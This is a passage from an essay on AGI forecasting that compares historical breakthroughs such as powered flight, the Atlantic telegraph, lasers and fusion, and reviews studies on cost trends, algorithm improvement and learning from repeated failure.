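Powered flight is the closest thing to a direct test. In the last months of 1903, one team tried to fly by enlarging a model that already worked, while another relied on a new way of controlling an aircraft. Samuel Langley led the first team. He was an astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution and had become interested in flight in 1886. According to Smithsonian magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History*, his early engine-driven models failed, but in May 1896 a 25-pound steam-powered one flew about 3,300 feet over the Potomac River. A newer model repeated the success six months later. The US War Department then gave him $50,000 towards a machine that could carry a man, which he built by scaling up the models. It fell into the river on launch on 7 October 1903, and again on 8 December.

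People already understood why simply enlarging an aircraft was risky. If a builder makes an aircraft four times as long, wide and thick, its wings have 16 times the area but it weighs 64 times as much, so every square foot of wing must support four times the weight. The builder can save weight by making the parts thinner, but they may break. Peter Jakab, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, told the magazine that Langley had not grasped how the loads on the structure grow with size. Langley's machine also gave its pilot little control.

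Octave Chanute (1904), an engineer who had built gliders and knew the Wright brothers, was less sure that the design was at fault. He thought the launching gear had probably caused both failures, so they did not prove the machine worthless. But he expected an enlarged copy of the models to be very frail. Glenn Curtiss got Langley's machine briefly into the air in 1914, but only after modifying it, so the flight did not settle whether the design or the launching gear was at fault. The failures are therefore weaker evidence against scaling than in the usual account.

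But Chanute could also point to Hiram Maxim and Clément Ader, who, like Langley, had gone from models to full-size machines. Maxim had spent about $100,000 on an 8,000-pound steam-powered machine, which tore up part of its guard rail and broke in 1894. Ader had spent a similar sum, mostly from the French army, on his third full-size machine, which the army gave up on in 1897. Chanute thought all three men had failed because their machines lacked stability.

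Wilbur and Orville Wright left the engine until last. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, they explain that they thought it wasteful to put expensive machinery on wings that nobody knew how to manage. Most earlier designers had wanted an aircraft that would right itself, for example by setting the wings in a shallow V. That worked in calm air but not in gusts. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who made more than 2,000 glides, balanced by shifting his body. He died in 1896 after a gust overturned his glider.

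The Wrights saw that Lilienthal's technique could not work for big aircraft, because the disturbing forces grow with the wings and the wind while the pilot's weight and reach stay the same. They twisted the wings instead, so that the wind supplied the force that restored balance. That force grows in proportion to the disturbance, so the change of method also made larger aircraft possible.

The Wright brothers had also tried scaling. Their first glider, in 1900, produced too little lift, so in 1901 they increased the wing area from 165 to 308 square feet, more than Lilienthal or Chanute had considered safe. The lift again fell far short of their calculations. Wright and Wright recall that they then stopped trusting the published tables of air pressure and built two instruments to take their own measurements. They tabulated results for nearly 50 surfaces at angles from zero to 45 degrees.

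They were only partly right about the tables. The brothers were surprised to find that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The main error was in Smeaton's coefficient, an eighteenth-century estimate of the force of wind on a flat surface, which designers used to convert the tables' values into pounds of lift. This error made them greatly overestimate how much lift a wing would produce.

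The new measurements helped the Wrights design efficient wings and propellers. Their 1903 aircraft weighed at least 750 pounds with its pilot and had a 12-horsepower engine, so it carried more than 60 pounds per horsepower. By Chanute's figures, the best powered models had carried 30 to 55 pounds per horsepower, Ader's machine 27 and Maxim's about 22. Langley had an engine of about 52 horsepower, so lack of power did not cause his failures. On 17 December, nine days after Langley's second failure, the Wrights made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

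How long powered flight took to achieve depends on when one starts counting. Chanute thought people had been fascinated by flight for 4,000 or 5,000 years. Ader built his first full-size machine in 1872, 31 years before the Wrights succeeded. The Wrights needed just over three years from their first glider trials. By 1900, the field had been failing for about 30 years. The Lindy rule gives even odds that something will last as long again as it already has, so a forecaster who applied it then would have given even odds of success by 1930.

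Experts disagreed widely just before the first flight. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the astronomer Simon Newcomb used the same law about area and weight to argue that the smallest flying machine would be the first to succeed, and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought that carrying a man would require a new metal or a new force. In an October 1903 article, quoted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he also asked how a pilot could land, since the machine would fall as soon as it slowed down. Lilienthal had already landed safely about 2,000 times before he died in 1896.

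Newcomb had the scaling law right, but it compares large and small versions of the same design, so it does not rule out a large machine with a good enough design. When Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American pointed out that his aircraft had needed no new force or material. Chanute, who had studied past failures and watched the Wrights glide, was much more optimistic than Newcomb. But being close to the work did not guarantee a good forecast. Wilbur Wright later admitted that in 1901 he had told his brother people would not fly for fifty years.

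### The Atlantic telegraph

The Atlantic telegraph took many attempts, but the cable that lasted worked on the same principle as the first. In 1856 investors set up a company to lay a cable of nearly 2,000 miles between Ireland and Newfoundland. According to *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*, this was more than six times the length of any existing undersea cable. The company planned to have it working within ten months.

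The number of failed attempts to lay a transatlantic telegraph cable depends on what counts as an attempt. Grace lists five expeditions: one in 1857, two in 1858, one in 1865 and one in 1866. The scholarly history counts each time the crews tried to lay the cable, for a total of eight: two that ended in breaks in August 1857, three more in June 1858, a success that August, and one each in 1865 and 1866. The cable of August 1858 soon stopped working, so only the 1866 attempt immediately gave lasting service. The success rate is therefore 20% per expedition or 12.5% per attempt at laying.

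A major difficulty was that a long undersea cable stores electric charge, which delays and blurs the signals. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had calculated that the delay grows with the square of the cable's length, so a cable six times as long would have 36 times the delay. A thicker copper core reduces the delay because it has less resistance.

Charles Bright (1903) reports in *The Story of the Atlantic Cable* that the project's chief engineer wanted 392 pounds of copper per nautical mile, but the company used 107. The backers wanted to finish that year and keep costs down, and Michael Faraday and Samuel Morse had both advised that thinner wires would carry signals faster. Thomson warned that the chosen cable would work slowly, but this did not change the decision.

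Other experts doubted that an Atlantic cable could work at all. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, called it "a mathematical impossibility" to lay a cable safely at such depths, and said no signal would get through one that long. The cable completed in August 1858 proved him wrong on both points, but it had effectively stopped working by early September. The last faint signals came on 20 October. By Bright's count, it had carried 732 messages.

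Bright blames the company's electrician, Wildman Whitehouse, who had used about 2,000 volts on a cable that had worked with much less. But Bright was the chief engineer's son, so he was not a neutral judge. The IET, a British engineering society, also cites faults in the cable's manufacture and damage from the laying machinery. According to the scholarly history, Whitehouse deserves a substantial share of the blame, but others who arguably deserved as much escaped it. The cable probably failed because of several ordinary mistakes, most of them made worse by the rush.

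No one tried again for seven years, which Grace attributes mostly to a lack of support for the project. In 1861 an official inquiry recommended standard materials and methods, and Thomson's precise measurements of resistance made it easier to check the quality of a cable. The new cable was about twice as heavy, with nearly three times as much copper in its core. It snapped in 1865 after the *Great Eastern* had laid more than a thousand miles of it. The ship laid another in 1866, then recovered the broken one and completed it.

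The telegraph succeeded partly through scaling, with more copper, a bigger ship and more money. The company had started with £350,000. Brunel, who built the ship, reportedly estimated in 1856 that doing the job properly would cost about £2 million, close to the eventual total. Almost every attempt had failed by late 1858, but it would have been a mistake to conclude then that the method itself was wrong.

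### Penicillin, the laser and superconductors

Most of the delay in developing penicillin came after its discovery. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould in his London laboratory was killing bacteria. Over the next few years, at least two groups tried to purify the active substance and gave up, largely because it broke down easily. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took up the problem at Oxford in the late 1930s, and by 1940 their team had enough to protect infected mice. Their first patient, in 1941, improved at first but died after the supply ran out.

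Korzekwa attributes much of penicillin's ten-year delay to doubt and misunderstanding about its chemistry and medical value. Researchers agreed that the mould made something that stopped bacteria, but disagreed about whether it was soluble, stable and useful as a medicine. Fleming insisted that it was suitable only for surface infections. Taking a drug from a living organism was a change of method from the synthetic drugs doctors already had, but treating large numbers of patients also required larger-scale production, which American firms achieved by learning to grow the mould in huge tanks. The length of the delay makes the problem look harder than it was, since very few people worked on it during the 1930s.

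The laser came much faster. Physicists had built the maser, a similar device for microwaves, in 1954. In 1958 Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published a paper on how to do the same with light, and several laboratories started work. Theodore Maiman succeeded first, in May 1960, with a small ruby crystal and a photographic flash lamp. Schawlow and others had considered that kind of ruby unsuitable, partly because an earlier measurement suggested that it wasted nearly all the light it absorbed. Maiman repeated the measurement and found that the ruby wasted far less.

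According to Korzekwa, few of the competitors had expected the winning design to work. They were pursuing designs with clearer practical uses, which were harder to build. But two other types of laser worked before the end of 1960, so a count of failures made on the day Maiman succeeded would have included projects that were only a few months behind.

Physicists discovered the first superconductor in 1911, when they cooled mercury to about 4 degrees above absolute zero. By 1973 they had found a compound that superconducted at about 23 degrees, and that record stood for 13 years. Most physicists in the field were studying metals and alloys, and many suspected that the limit was around 30 degrees.

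Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, began testing oxides for superconductivity in 1983. Oxides are ceramics, most of which barely conduct electricity. After more than two years without success, they turned to copper oxides, and in January 1986 they saw signs of superconductivity at around 30 kelvin. Other physicists started searching the same family of compounds and passed 90 kelvin within about a year. The change of method was to use a new class of material, and it came after 75 years of work on superconductors in general but less than three years of this particular search.

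### The first nuclear weapon

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, less than seven years after chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom at the end of 1938. As late as 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, had dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The bomb worked in its first full test, so a simple count of failed attempts gives zero.

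That zero leaves out many failures inside the project. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of making bomb material in parallel and dropped some. Its scientists had planned to set off plutonium by firing one piece into another, as in a gun. They abandoned this in 1944, when they found that plutonium from reactors released so many stray neutrons that the explosion would start too early and fizzle. They switched to squeezing a ball of plutonium with explosives. If separate companies had tried these approaches one after another, a historian would probably record several failures over a much longer period.

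The bomb needed scaling as well as a new principle, because producing the uranium and plutonium took enormous factories. Korzekwa reports that the project's own scientists gave widely varying estimates of the bomb's power, and some expected it not to work at all. The disagreement was narrower than in 1933, because it concerned one device and the physics of a chain reaction was no longer in serious doubt.

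### Fusion power

Fusion power is the only one of the seven that has not yet succeeded commercially. It would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, and governments have funded research on it since around 1950. In January 1958 British scientists announced that their ZETA machine had probably achieved fusion, but they had to withdraw the claim within months. In 1968 Soviet researchers reported much better results from a different design, the tokamak, which holds hot gas in a ring-shaped magnetic field. British scientists confirmed the results the next year, and much of the field switched to tokamaks.

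Since then researchers have mostly scaled up tokamaks. In 1997 the JET machine in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power, about two-thirds of the power used to heat the fuel. The first experiment to produce more fusion energy than it delivered to its target used yet another method, lasers. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a target and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy back. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the fusion output was about 1% of the electricity used.

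In 2026, no fusion plant sells electricity. Under its 2024 schedule, ITER, a giant international tokamak being built in France, is due to begin research operations in 2034 and to start using the fuel it needs for full power in 2039. Private companies have earlier targets. Helion, for example, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028. Some tokamak companies build their magnets from later versions of the 1987 superconductors, which allow a smaller machine. Experts still disagree about which design will work commercially and when.

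Fusion research has had at least one important change of method, a great deal of scaling and several celebrated breakthroughs in more than 70 years, but it has not reached its original goal. This is some evidence against assuming that AGI needs one more breakthrough and will follow soon after it. However, fusion's goal is demanding, because a reactor has to compete on cost with other sources of electricity. If the goal had been to release large amounts of fusion energy at any cost, the hydrogen bomb would have met it in 1952.

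### The answers side by side

| Case | How long people tried | Failed attempts | What brought success | Expert opinion just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight (1903) | 31 years from Ader's first full-size machine; just over 3 for the Wrights' trials | At least three large powered projects, besides glider deaths | Change of method (active control), plus better data | From hopeful to "needs a new metal or force" |
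| Atlantic telegraph (1866) | About 10 years | Four of five expeditions, or seven of eight attempts at laying | Same method, with corrected and larger engineering | Divided over cable design and signalling |
| Penicillin as a medicine (1941) | About 12 years, with little effort for most of them | At least two efforts to purify it | Change of method, then scaling of production | Doubts about its stability and medical use |
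| Laser (1960) | About 2 years from the 1958 paper | Unclear; several rivals were merely slower | Change of method | Few expected the winning design to work |
| High-temperature superconductors (1986) | 75 years for the field; under 3 for the successful search | Many unsuccessful compounds | Change of method (new class of material) | Most were searching elsewhere |
| Nuclear weapon (1945) | Under 7 years from the splitting of uranium | No failed full tests, but several abandoned designs | Change of method and scaling together | Estimates ranged from a dud to a huge explosion |
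| Fusion power | More than 70 years so far | Many, with no agreed count | No commercial success yet | Divided |

In five of the six finished cases, success involved a change of method. It would be wrong to treat this as a base rate of 83%, because these are famous inventions and several became famous for working in a new way. A list of equally valuable but duller improvements, such as larger container ships or cheaper steel, might show the opposite pattern. Fusion is included because its lack of success so far is also famous, so it cannot represent all the projects that people quietly abandoned.

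Even if the six cases were a random sample, they would be too few to estimate the true share precisely. Five out of six gives a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to nearly 100%. The classifications are also debatable. Someone who thinks that the crucial step for penicillin was better purification and that the bomb was mainly an industrial achievement could reduce the count to three.

The cases are more useful as counterexamples to simple rules. Langley's models flew but his full-size machine did not, so a method that works on a small scale may need more than enlargement. The telegraph shows that repeated failure does not always mean the method is wrong. A long record of failure is also weak evidence of how much longer success will take once someone finds the right approach, since the Wrights and the IBM researchers each needed only about three years in fields that had been stuck for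 much longer.

Scaling and changes of method were also more closely connected than people debating AI often assume. Wing-twisting gave the pilot a controlling force that grew with the size of the aircraft. Penicillin needed industrial production before it could treat more than a few patients, and the atomic bomb needed factories before anyone could test the new physics. A forecaster who asks only whether AI needs "scaling or a new idea" may miss the possibility that a fairly small new idea will make further scaling effective.

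### Korzekwa's four patterns

Korzekwa proposed four regularities in how major technologies arrive: the first version is nearly always poor, improvement afterwards is fast, lesser advances usually come first, and experts disagree until the end. He noted that his sample favoured suspected discontinuities with clear measures of progress. The telegraph, penicillin, the laser and the atomic bomb mostly fit, as expected, because they were among his examples. The Wrights' first flights, the superconductors and fusion are a fairer test because he did not use them as examples.

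**Poor first versions.** Korzekwa suggests that inventors reach a milestone sooner if they concentrate on the one or two qualities it requires and neglect everything else. Three examples fit this pattern well. The Wrights' longest flight on the first day covered 852 feet, and a gust wrecked the aircraft soon afterwards. The first copper-oxide superconductors were brittle ceramics that still needed extreme cooling. The National Ignition Facility's 2022 shot, if it counts as a first version, used about a hundred times as much electrical energy as it produced from fusion.

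A very poor first version of a technology can still be valuable if it does something that nothing else can. Korzekwa gives the 1858 telegraph cable, which took about 16 hours to send a 98-word message, as an example of a first version with little practical value. But Bright describes two short messages sent over it that cancelled orders for British regiments in Canada to sail home. The authorities estimated that these messages saved £50,000 to £60,000, about a sixth of the cable company's original capital.

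Korzekwa himself gives the atomic bomb as an exception. Its makers worked in secret, in a hurry and with extremely scarce materials, so they solved many practical problems before testing anything. He thinks that without these constraints they would probably have built a test device too impractical to use as a weapon. He warns that a multi-billion-dollar government AI project might likewise produce a first version that is already powerful enough to be dangerous.

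Some technologies improved quickly after the first success, although in flight the improvement was delayed. Wright and Wright report that their aircraft sometimes rolled over in turns, and that they did not fully solve the problem until September 1905. Within weeks of solving it, they flew 24 miles, about 150 times as far as on their first day of powered flight. The record temperature for superconductors roughly tripled in about a year and reached about 133 kelvin by 1993, after which progress slowed sharply. The energy released by chemical explosives per unit of weight rose by only 20% in the century before 1945. Korzekwa writes that by 1960 some nuclear weapons released a thousand times as much energy per unit of weight as the first nuclear weapon.

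In other cases, years of little progress followed the first success. The failure of the 1858 cable made investors more reluctant, and no one had a better one for eight years. In April 2025, more than two years after its 2022 shot, the National Ignition Facility produced about 8.6 megajoules. This was less than three times the 2022 yield and brought a power plant only slightly closer. Korzekwa considers this pattern less robust than the first. His example is telecommunications, where capacity multiplied by distance doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years after it, but he adds that a single accelerating curve could fit the whole 150 years. If so, fibre may not have caused the change of pace.

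Korzekwa found it hard to think of a clear exception to the pattern of lesser advances preceding a breakthrough. Flight fits the pattern, since Langley's models and thousands of glides by Lilienthal and Chanute's team preceded the Wrights' success. Yet the years just before 1903 did not feel like a time of accelerating progress. The Wrights remembered 1885 to 1900 as a period of great activity that ended in deaths and abandoned projects. By their account, the public then grouped would-be aviators with inventors of perpetual motion machines.

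Superconductors are an exception if the major discovery was the first copper-oxide superconductor in 1986, which came after 13 years without a new record. But the case fits the pattern if the major discovery was the 1987 material that superconducts at a much higher temperature, because the 1986 discovery then counts as the lesser advance that came first. The pattern is hard to refute when there is this much choice about which discovery to count. Korzekwa also suggests that a general speedup in technology between about 1700 and 1950 might explain the whole pattern, since almost any invention from that period would have followed unusually fast progress.

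**Disagreement until the end.** Every case in the table includes some disagreement or doubt. Korzekwa distinguishes this from a lack of basic understanding, because the researchers he studied mostly agreed about what the problem was and knew what they did not know. Flight fits this distinction less well, since the Wrights wrote that they and their predecessors had been "simply groping in the dark", using data in which they could not tell truth from error. Superconductors raise a different problem, because most physicists had not debated copper oxides at all before 1986. Korzekwa also points out that the teams racing to fly the Atlantic in 1919 had no major disagreement about how to do it.

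Even if this pattern is real, it helps little in forecasting dates. Suppose experts disagree in 95% of the years just before a success and in 90% of all other years. If a forecaster put the chance of success next year at 2% before asking the experts, finding that they disagree would raise it only to about 2.1%. Disagreement can also last a long time, as it has for decades among experts on fusion. The pattern does, however, undermine the argument that AGI must be far away because researchers cannot agree on how to build it.

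Korzekwa put the chance that at least one of the four patterns is mostly wrong at roughly 50%, which still allows a fair amount of confidence in each. If the four were equally reliable and independent, each would have about an 84% chance of being broadly right, since 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5. They probably aren't independent, because they come from the same biased sample. Korzekwa expected that new evidence would mostly lead him to apply the patterns to a narrower set of technologies. It is uncertain whether AI belongs in that set, since it may improve through a long series of modest systems with no obvious first version.

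## Large data sets on trends, algorithms and repeated failure

Case histories can show how breakthroughs happen but not how often, because people choose interesting cases. Four larger studies reduce this problem by covering dozens of technologies, more than a hundred kinds of algorithm, or hundreds of thousands of attempts. Some of the problem remains because each study has its own rule for what to include.

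### Forecasting costs from past costs

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tests how well a technology's past costs predict its future ones. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. Of these, 39 are chemicals or metals, and the rest include transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. The 13 they dropped include nuclear electricity, crude oil and corn. The results therefore apply to technologies already known to be getting cheaper, and don't estimate the chance that a new technology will get cheaper.

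The method generalizes Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. One could draw a straight line through the logarithm of past costs and treat departures from it as temporary. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

*y*(next year) = *y*(this year) + *μ* + shock

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, and the drift *μ* is the average yearly change in *y*, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so an unusually large fall in cost in one year permanently lowers the expected path.

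To make a forecast, one takes today's cost and extends the average rate of the past *m* years. This can go wrong because future shocks add up, and also because the past average is only an estimate of the true drift, so any error in it is multiplied by the number of years ahead. If *K* is the size of a typical yearly shock, the variance of the forecast error *τ* years ahead is roughly

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

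With five years of past changes, the bracket equals 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the bracket, so it is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one. With 33 years of past changes, the bracket at twenty years is only 32.

Farmer and Lafond then made 6,391 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead, as if from various points in the past. The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula implies, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as expected. One reason is that good and bad years tend to cluster. They added a single number to account for this clustering, the same for all technologies, and chose it to match the observed errors. The match in the overall size of the errors is therefore unsurprising, but it is more impressive that one number worked at nearly every horizon up to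 twenty years.

But when they estimated the clustering directly from the cost data, they got 0.25 rather than the 0.63 needed to match the errors. Most of the series are too short for a reliable estimate, but lasting changes in a trend, which the model does not include, may cause some of the extra error.

Their forecast for solar panels shows how the method works. In 2013 a panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, after 33 years in which the price had fallen by about 10% a year with a typical shock of 0.15. The central forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is

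0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) ≈ $0.15 per watt.

The basic formula gives a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33) ≈ 0.76 on the logarithmic scale, and allowing for clustering raises it to about 1.03. With the larger value, there is roughly a two-thirds chance of a price between 5 and 42 cents. That is an eightfold range for a forecast 17 years ahead, even with a long and fairly steady record. There is also about a 5% chance that panels will cost at least as much as in 2013, compared with just over 1% without the clustering.

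The model can also be used to estimate how often noise alone would look like a jump. To gain ten extra years of progress in one year, a technology needs a shock ten times its yearly drift. For solar panels, that is nearly seven times the typical shock, which would practically never happen if shocks follow a normal distribution. In one series, aluminium got cheaper by only about 2% a year with a typical shock of 8%, so it needs a shock 2.5 times the typical size, which the same distribution would produce in about 0.6% of years without any breakthrough. This supports AI Impacts' decision to count a jump as robust only if it clearly broke with an established trend.

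Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of shocks more extreme than a normal distribution would produce. They acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but conclude that the breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This supports forecasts of the cost of products already on sale. It is much weaker evidence about how soon someone will achieve something for the first time, since a technology has no cost history until it exists.

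Wright's law, which is older than Moore's law, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from the two laws and found that Wright's was only slightly better. When one was badly wrong, the other usually was too, and in the same direction. This is expected if production grows exponentially, because a fixed percentage per doubling then becomes a fixed percentage per year. The forecasts therefore don't show whether producing more makes a technology cheaper or whether production rises and costs fall over time without one causing the other.

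### Steps, waits and S-curves

Many managers expect a technology's performance to follow an S-curve, with slow progress at first, then rapid progress, then a levelling off as it nears some limit. On this view, a new technology starts below the old one, overtakes it once and stays ahead. If this pattern were reliable, a forecaster could treat a flattening curve as a sign that the current method was near its limit.

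In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested whether technologies improve along a single S-curve, using 14 technologies from four markets. Instead, performance typically stayed flat for a long time and then improved sharply. Competing technologies sometimes overtook each other more than once, and sometimes the new one never overtook the old, so there is no simple rate at which new technologies overtake old ones.

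Lighting shows why a flat curve is hard to interpret. In a later study, Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lamps stopped improving for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost twenty years, gas-discharge lamps improved substantially and regained the lead, so the plateau had not been a physical limit. A technology that overtakes another also does not necessarily replace it. Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James point out in *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation* (2021) that old and new technologies can coexist for a long time, partly because some customers use both.

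*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) turned the pattern into a forecasting model called "step and wait". The model predicts how long a technology will stay flat and how much it will then improve, based on its own history and those of the other technologies in the sample. The sample covered 25 technologies from six markets, including batteries, printers and display screens, with 804 technology-years of data. The estimates vary widely. Incandescent bulbs have an average predicted wait of about twenty years for an improvement of about 12%, while optical fibre has a wait of under two years for a ninefold improvement.

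They held back the last five years of data to test the forecasts. On their main measure, the step-and-wait model had a median error of 0.20, against 0.27 to 0.31 for three kinds of S-curve and 0.45 for exponential growth. A forecast of no change had an error of 0.24, lower than for any of the smooth curves and close to that of the step-and-wait model. Adding information such as the number of competing technologies cut the step-and-wait model's error to 0.13. On a second measure, which divides the error by the level of performance, this fuller version had an error of 7%, against 6% for the no-change forecast.

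The result shows that extrapolating a smooth curve over five years can be less accurate than forecasting no change, but the steps may not reflect how technologies develop. Sood and colleagues recorded only the best product on sale, so any laboratory progress between product launches appears in their data as no change. A five-year test also favors the forecast of no change for lamps that improve once every decade or two. And because Sood and colleagues counted any improvement as a step, however small, the number of steps is weak evidence of how often a technology changed method.

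This also explains how performance can improve in steps while the costs in Farmer and Lafond's data drift down fairly steadily. A factory can make the same screen for slightly less every year, even if resolution improves only when a new model comes out.

### Half of algorithms barely improve

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, so a better one is an unusually pure change of method. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each solving one problem, such as sorting a list. They considered only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer. They counted an algorithm as an improvement if it lowered the worst-case rate at which the number of steps grows with the size of the problem.

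By this definition, families improved an average of 1.44 times after their first algorithm, but the distribution was very uneven. Just under half improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because a new algorithm avoided the exponential growth in steps that earlier ones had needed. One example is arranging data in the search tree that makes lookups fastest. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found a method whose steps grow with the cube of the problem's size, and in the same year Hu and Tucker found one whose steps grow nearly in proportion to the size. By the time of the study, nobody had found an exact method whose steps grow more slowly.

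How these improvements compare with faster computer chips depends on the size of the problem:

| Number of data points | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median family's improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18% | 6% |
| One million | 30% | 15% |
| One billion | 43% | 28% |

Scaling can raise the value of an old algorithm, because the gain from a better algorithm can grow with the size of the data set. Nearest-neighbour search, for example, finds the stored item most similar to a new one. A simple algorithm compares the new item with all *n* stored items. A better one repeatedly discards about half of the remaining candidates, so it needs roughly log₂ *n* steps. With 100 items, that is about 7 steps instead of 100, or 15 times faster. With 100 million items, it is about 27 steps instead of 100 million, or nearly 4 million times faster. The discovery therefore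 helps users with large data sets far more, and it may look small when someone makes it and become important only after data sets have grown.

A better growth rate on paper may not make a program faster. Some advanced methods of matrix multiplication, for example, have so much fixed overhead that, as far as Sherry and Thompson knew, nobody had ever implemented them. They checked how common this problem is by reconstructing the full number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and found almost the same improvements as with growth rates alone. Overhead may matter more in the families they could not check, since complicated algorithms are harder to reconstruct.

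The choice of sample matters more. Textbooks include problems that people care about, which probably raises the improvement rate. Some algorithm families didn't improve because their first algorithm was already as good as possible, and counting those as failures would make research look less productive than it was. The study also excludes approximate methods, which people often use for hard problems. Training a neural network has no guaranteed exact answer, so the sample also leaves out gains in AI training efficiency.

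Still, the study gives a rate for changes of method that does not start from a list of famous successes, which is rare in this field. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families known by then, or about 4% a year. The share fell in later decades, perhaps because some algorithms had reached their theoretical best or because the remaining improvements were harder to find. The 4% rate is far above the 0.1% a year for large jumps in technology, but it includes some very small improvements. A forecaster who wants the rate of transformative improvements would need a much lower figure.

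### Does it help to fail more often?

None of these studies recorded failed attempts. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security*, looked for fields in which the record includes them, and found three:

- 776,721 applications by 139,091 scientists for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where success meant getting the money.
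- 58,111 startups backed by venture capital, where success meant a stock-market listing or a high-value sale.
- 170,350 attacks by 3,178 terrorist organizations, where "success" meant killing at least one person.

In all three data sets, the last failure before a success was better on average than the first, by measures such as the reviewers' score for a grant application (the evidence was weakest for startups). Attempts would not improve if success were pure luck, with the same odds every time. Long runs of failure were also more common than luck would produce, whereas they should be rarer if people simply learned from every failure.

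Yin and colleagues proposed a model that combines luck and learning. An attempt consists of many components, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant application, each with a quality *x* between 0 and 1. For each component, the applicant either reuses the best version from the last *k* attempts or writes a new one of random quality. The applicant is less likely to replace a better version, and does so with probability (1 − *x*)^*α*, where *x* is the quality of the existing version and *α* describes how readily the applicant leaves a good version alone.

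Small differences in *k* can then have large effects. Suppose *α* is 0.6 and a component has a quality of 0.99, so the chance of a rewrite is about 6% per attempt. An applicant who looks back only at the last attempt will nearly always lose the good version after one rewrite, so it survives for about 16 attempts. An applicant who looks back at the last two attempts loses it only after two bad rewrites in a row, so it survives for about 250 attempts. A quality of 0.999 is ten times as rare among new versions. If the applicant looks back at one attempt, such a version lasts only about four times as long as one with a quality of 0.99, which does not make up for its rarity. If the applicant looks back at two, it lasts about sixteen times as long, so the very best versions can gradually take over.

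In general, good versions accumulate only if *k* is greater than 1/*α*, which is 1.67 in this example. If *k* is below that threshold, quality soon stops improving however often the person tries, whereas above it each attempt tends to be better and quicker to prepare than the last. The long-run rate of improvement stops rising once *k* passes a second threshold, 1/*α* + 1, so looking back much further adds little.

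The data fit several of the model's predictions. People who eventually succeeded took less and less time between failures, while those who never did showed no such trend. The two groups' first attempts were about equally good, but only those who later succeeded improved noticeably on the second, although for grants this difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. A simple statistical model that used only the timing of a scientist's first three failures would rank an eventual winner above a non-winner about 70% of the time.

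The two groups failed about equally often, which is the most important finding for base rates. The people who never succeeded had generally not given up sooner. A count of past attempts is therefore not very informative unless one also knows whether each attempt kept what had worked before. The Wright brothers seem to have been the improving kind, since they kept their control system while they redesigned their wings.

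It is less certain that memory separates the groups. Nobody observed *k* or *α*, or watched applicants decide which parts to reuse. Scientists who are losing interest in a grant might also take longer to reapply and put less into the next version, which would produce much the same pattern. Yin and colleagues thought it unlikely that the unsuccessful were putting their effort elsewhere, because the pattern appeared in three such different fields. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't test the possibility directly.

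Other studies differ on how much people learn from failure. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, which predates Yin's paper, criticizes the usual statistical test for such learning and finds little sign of it among liver-transplant surgeons. In some versions of the analysis, a failed operation made another failure more likely. *Early-career setback and future career impact* finds that a setback hurt some scientists' careers and strengthened others', and that the departure of weaker scientists explains only part of the improvement. Both results are compatible with some people improving after failure and others not.

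Forecasters should therefore be wary of giving every attempt the same chance of success, as in the earlier example, where thirty attempts at 5% each had a 79% chance of at least one success. A forecaster may not know whether a field is making progress, with a 9% chance per attempt, or is stuck, with a 1% chance. If the two are equally likely, the average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one success in thirty attempts falls to 60%. If all thirty fail, the field is probably stuck, and the next attempt has about a 1.6% chance of success.

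These data differ from a search for a new technology because thousands of scientists win NIH grants, so applicants know that success is possible and roughly what it looks like. Researchers trying to build something that no one has built before may all be keeping and refining components of a design that cannot work. The model leaves out this possibility, since every component in it can in principle approach a perfect score.

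### How jumps add up to a smooth trend

Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms improved in large, infrequent steps while computer hardware improved smoothly. But hardware also depends on inventions, and its progress can look smooth partly because a computer has many parts that improve at different times.

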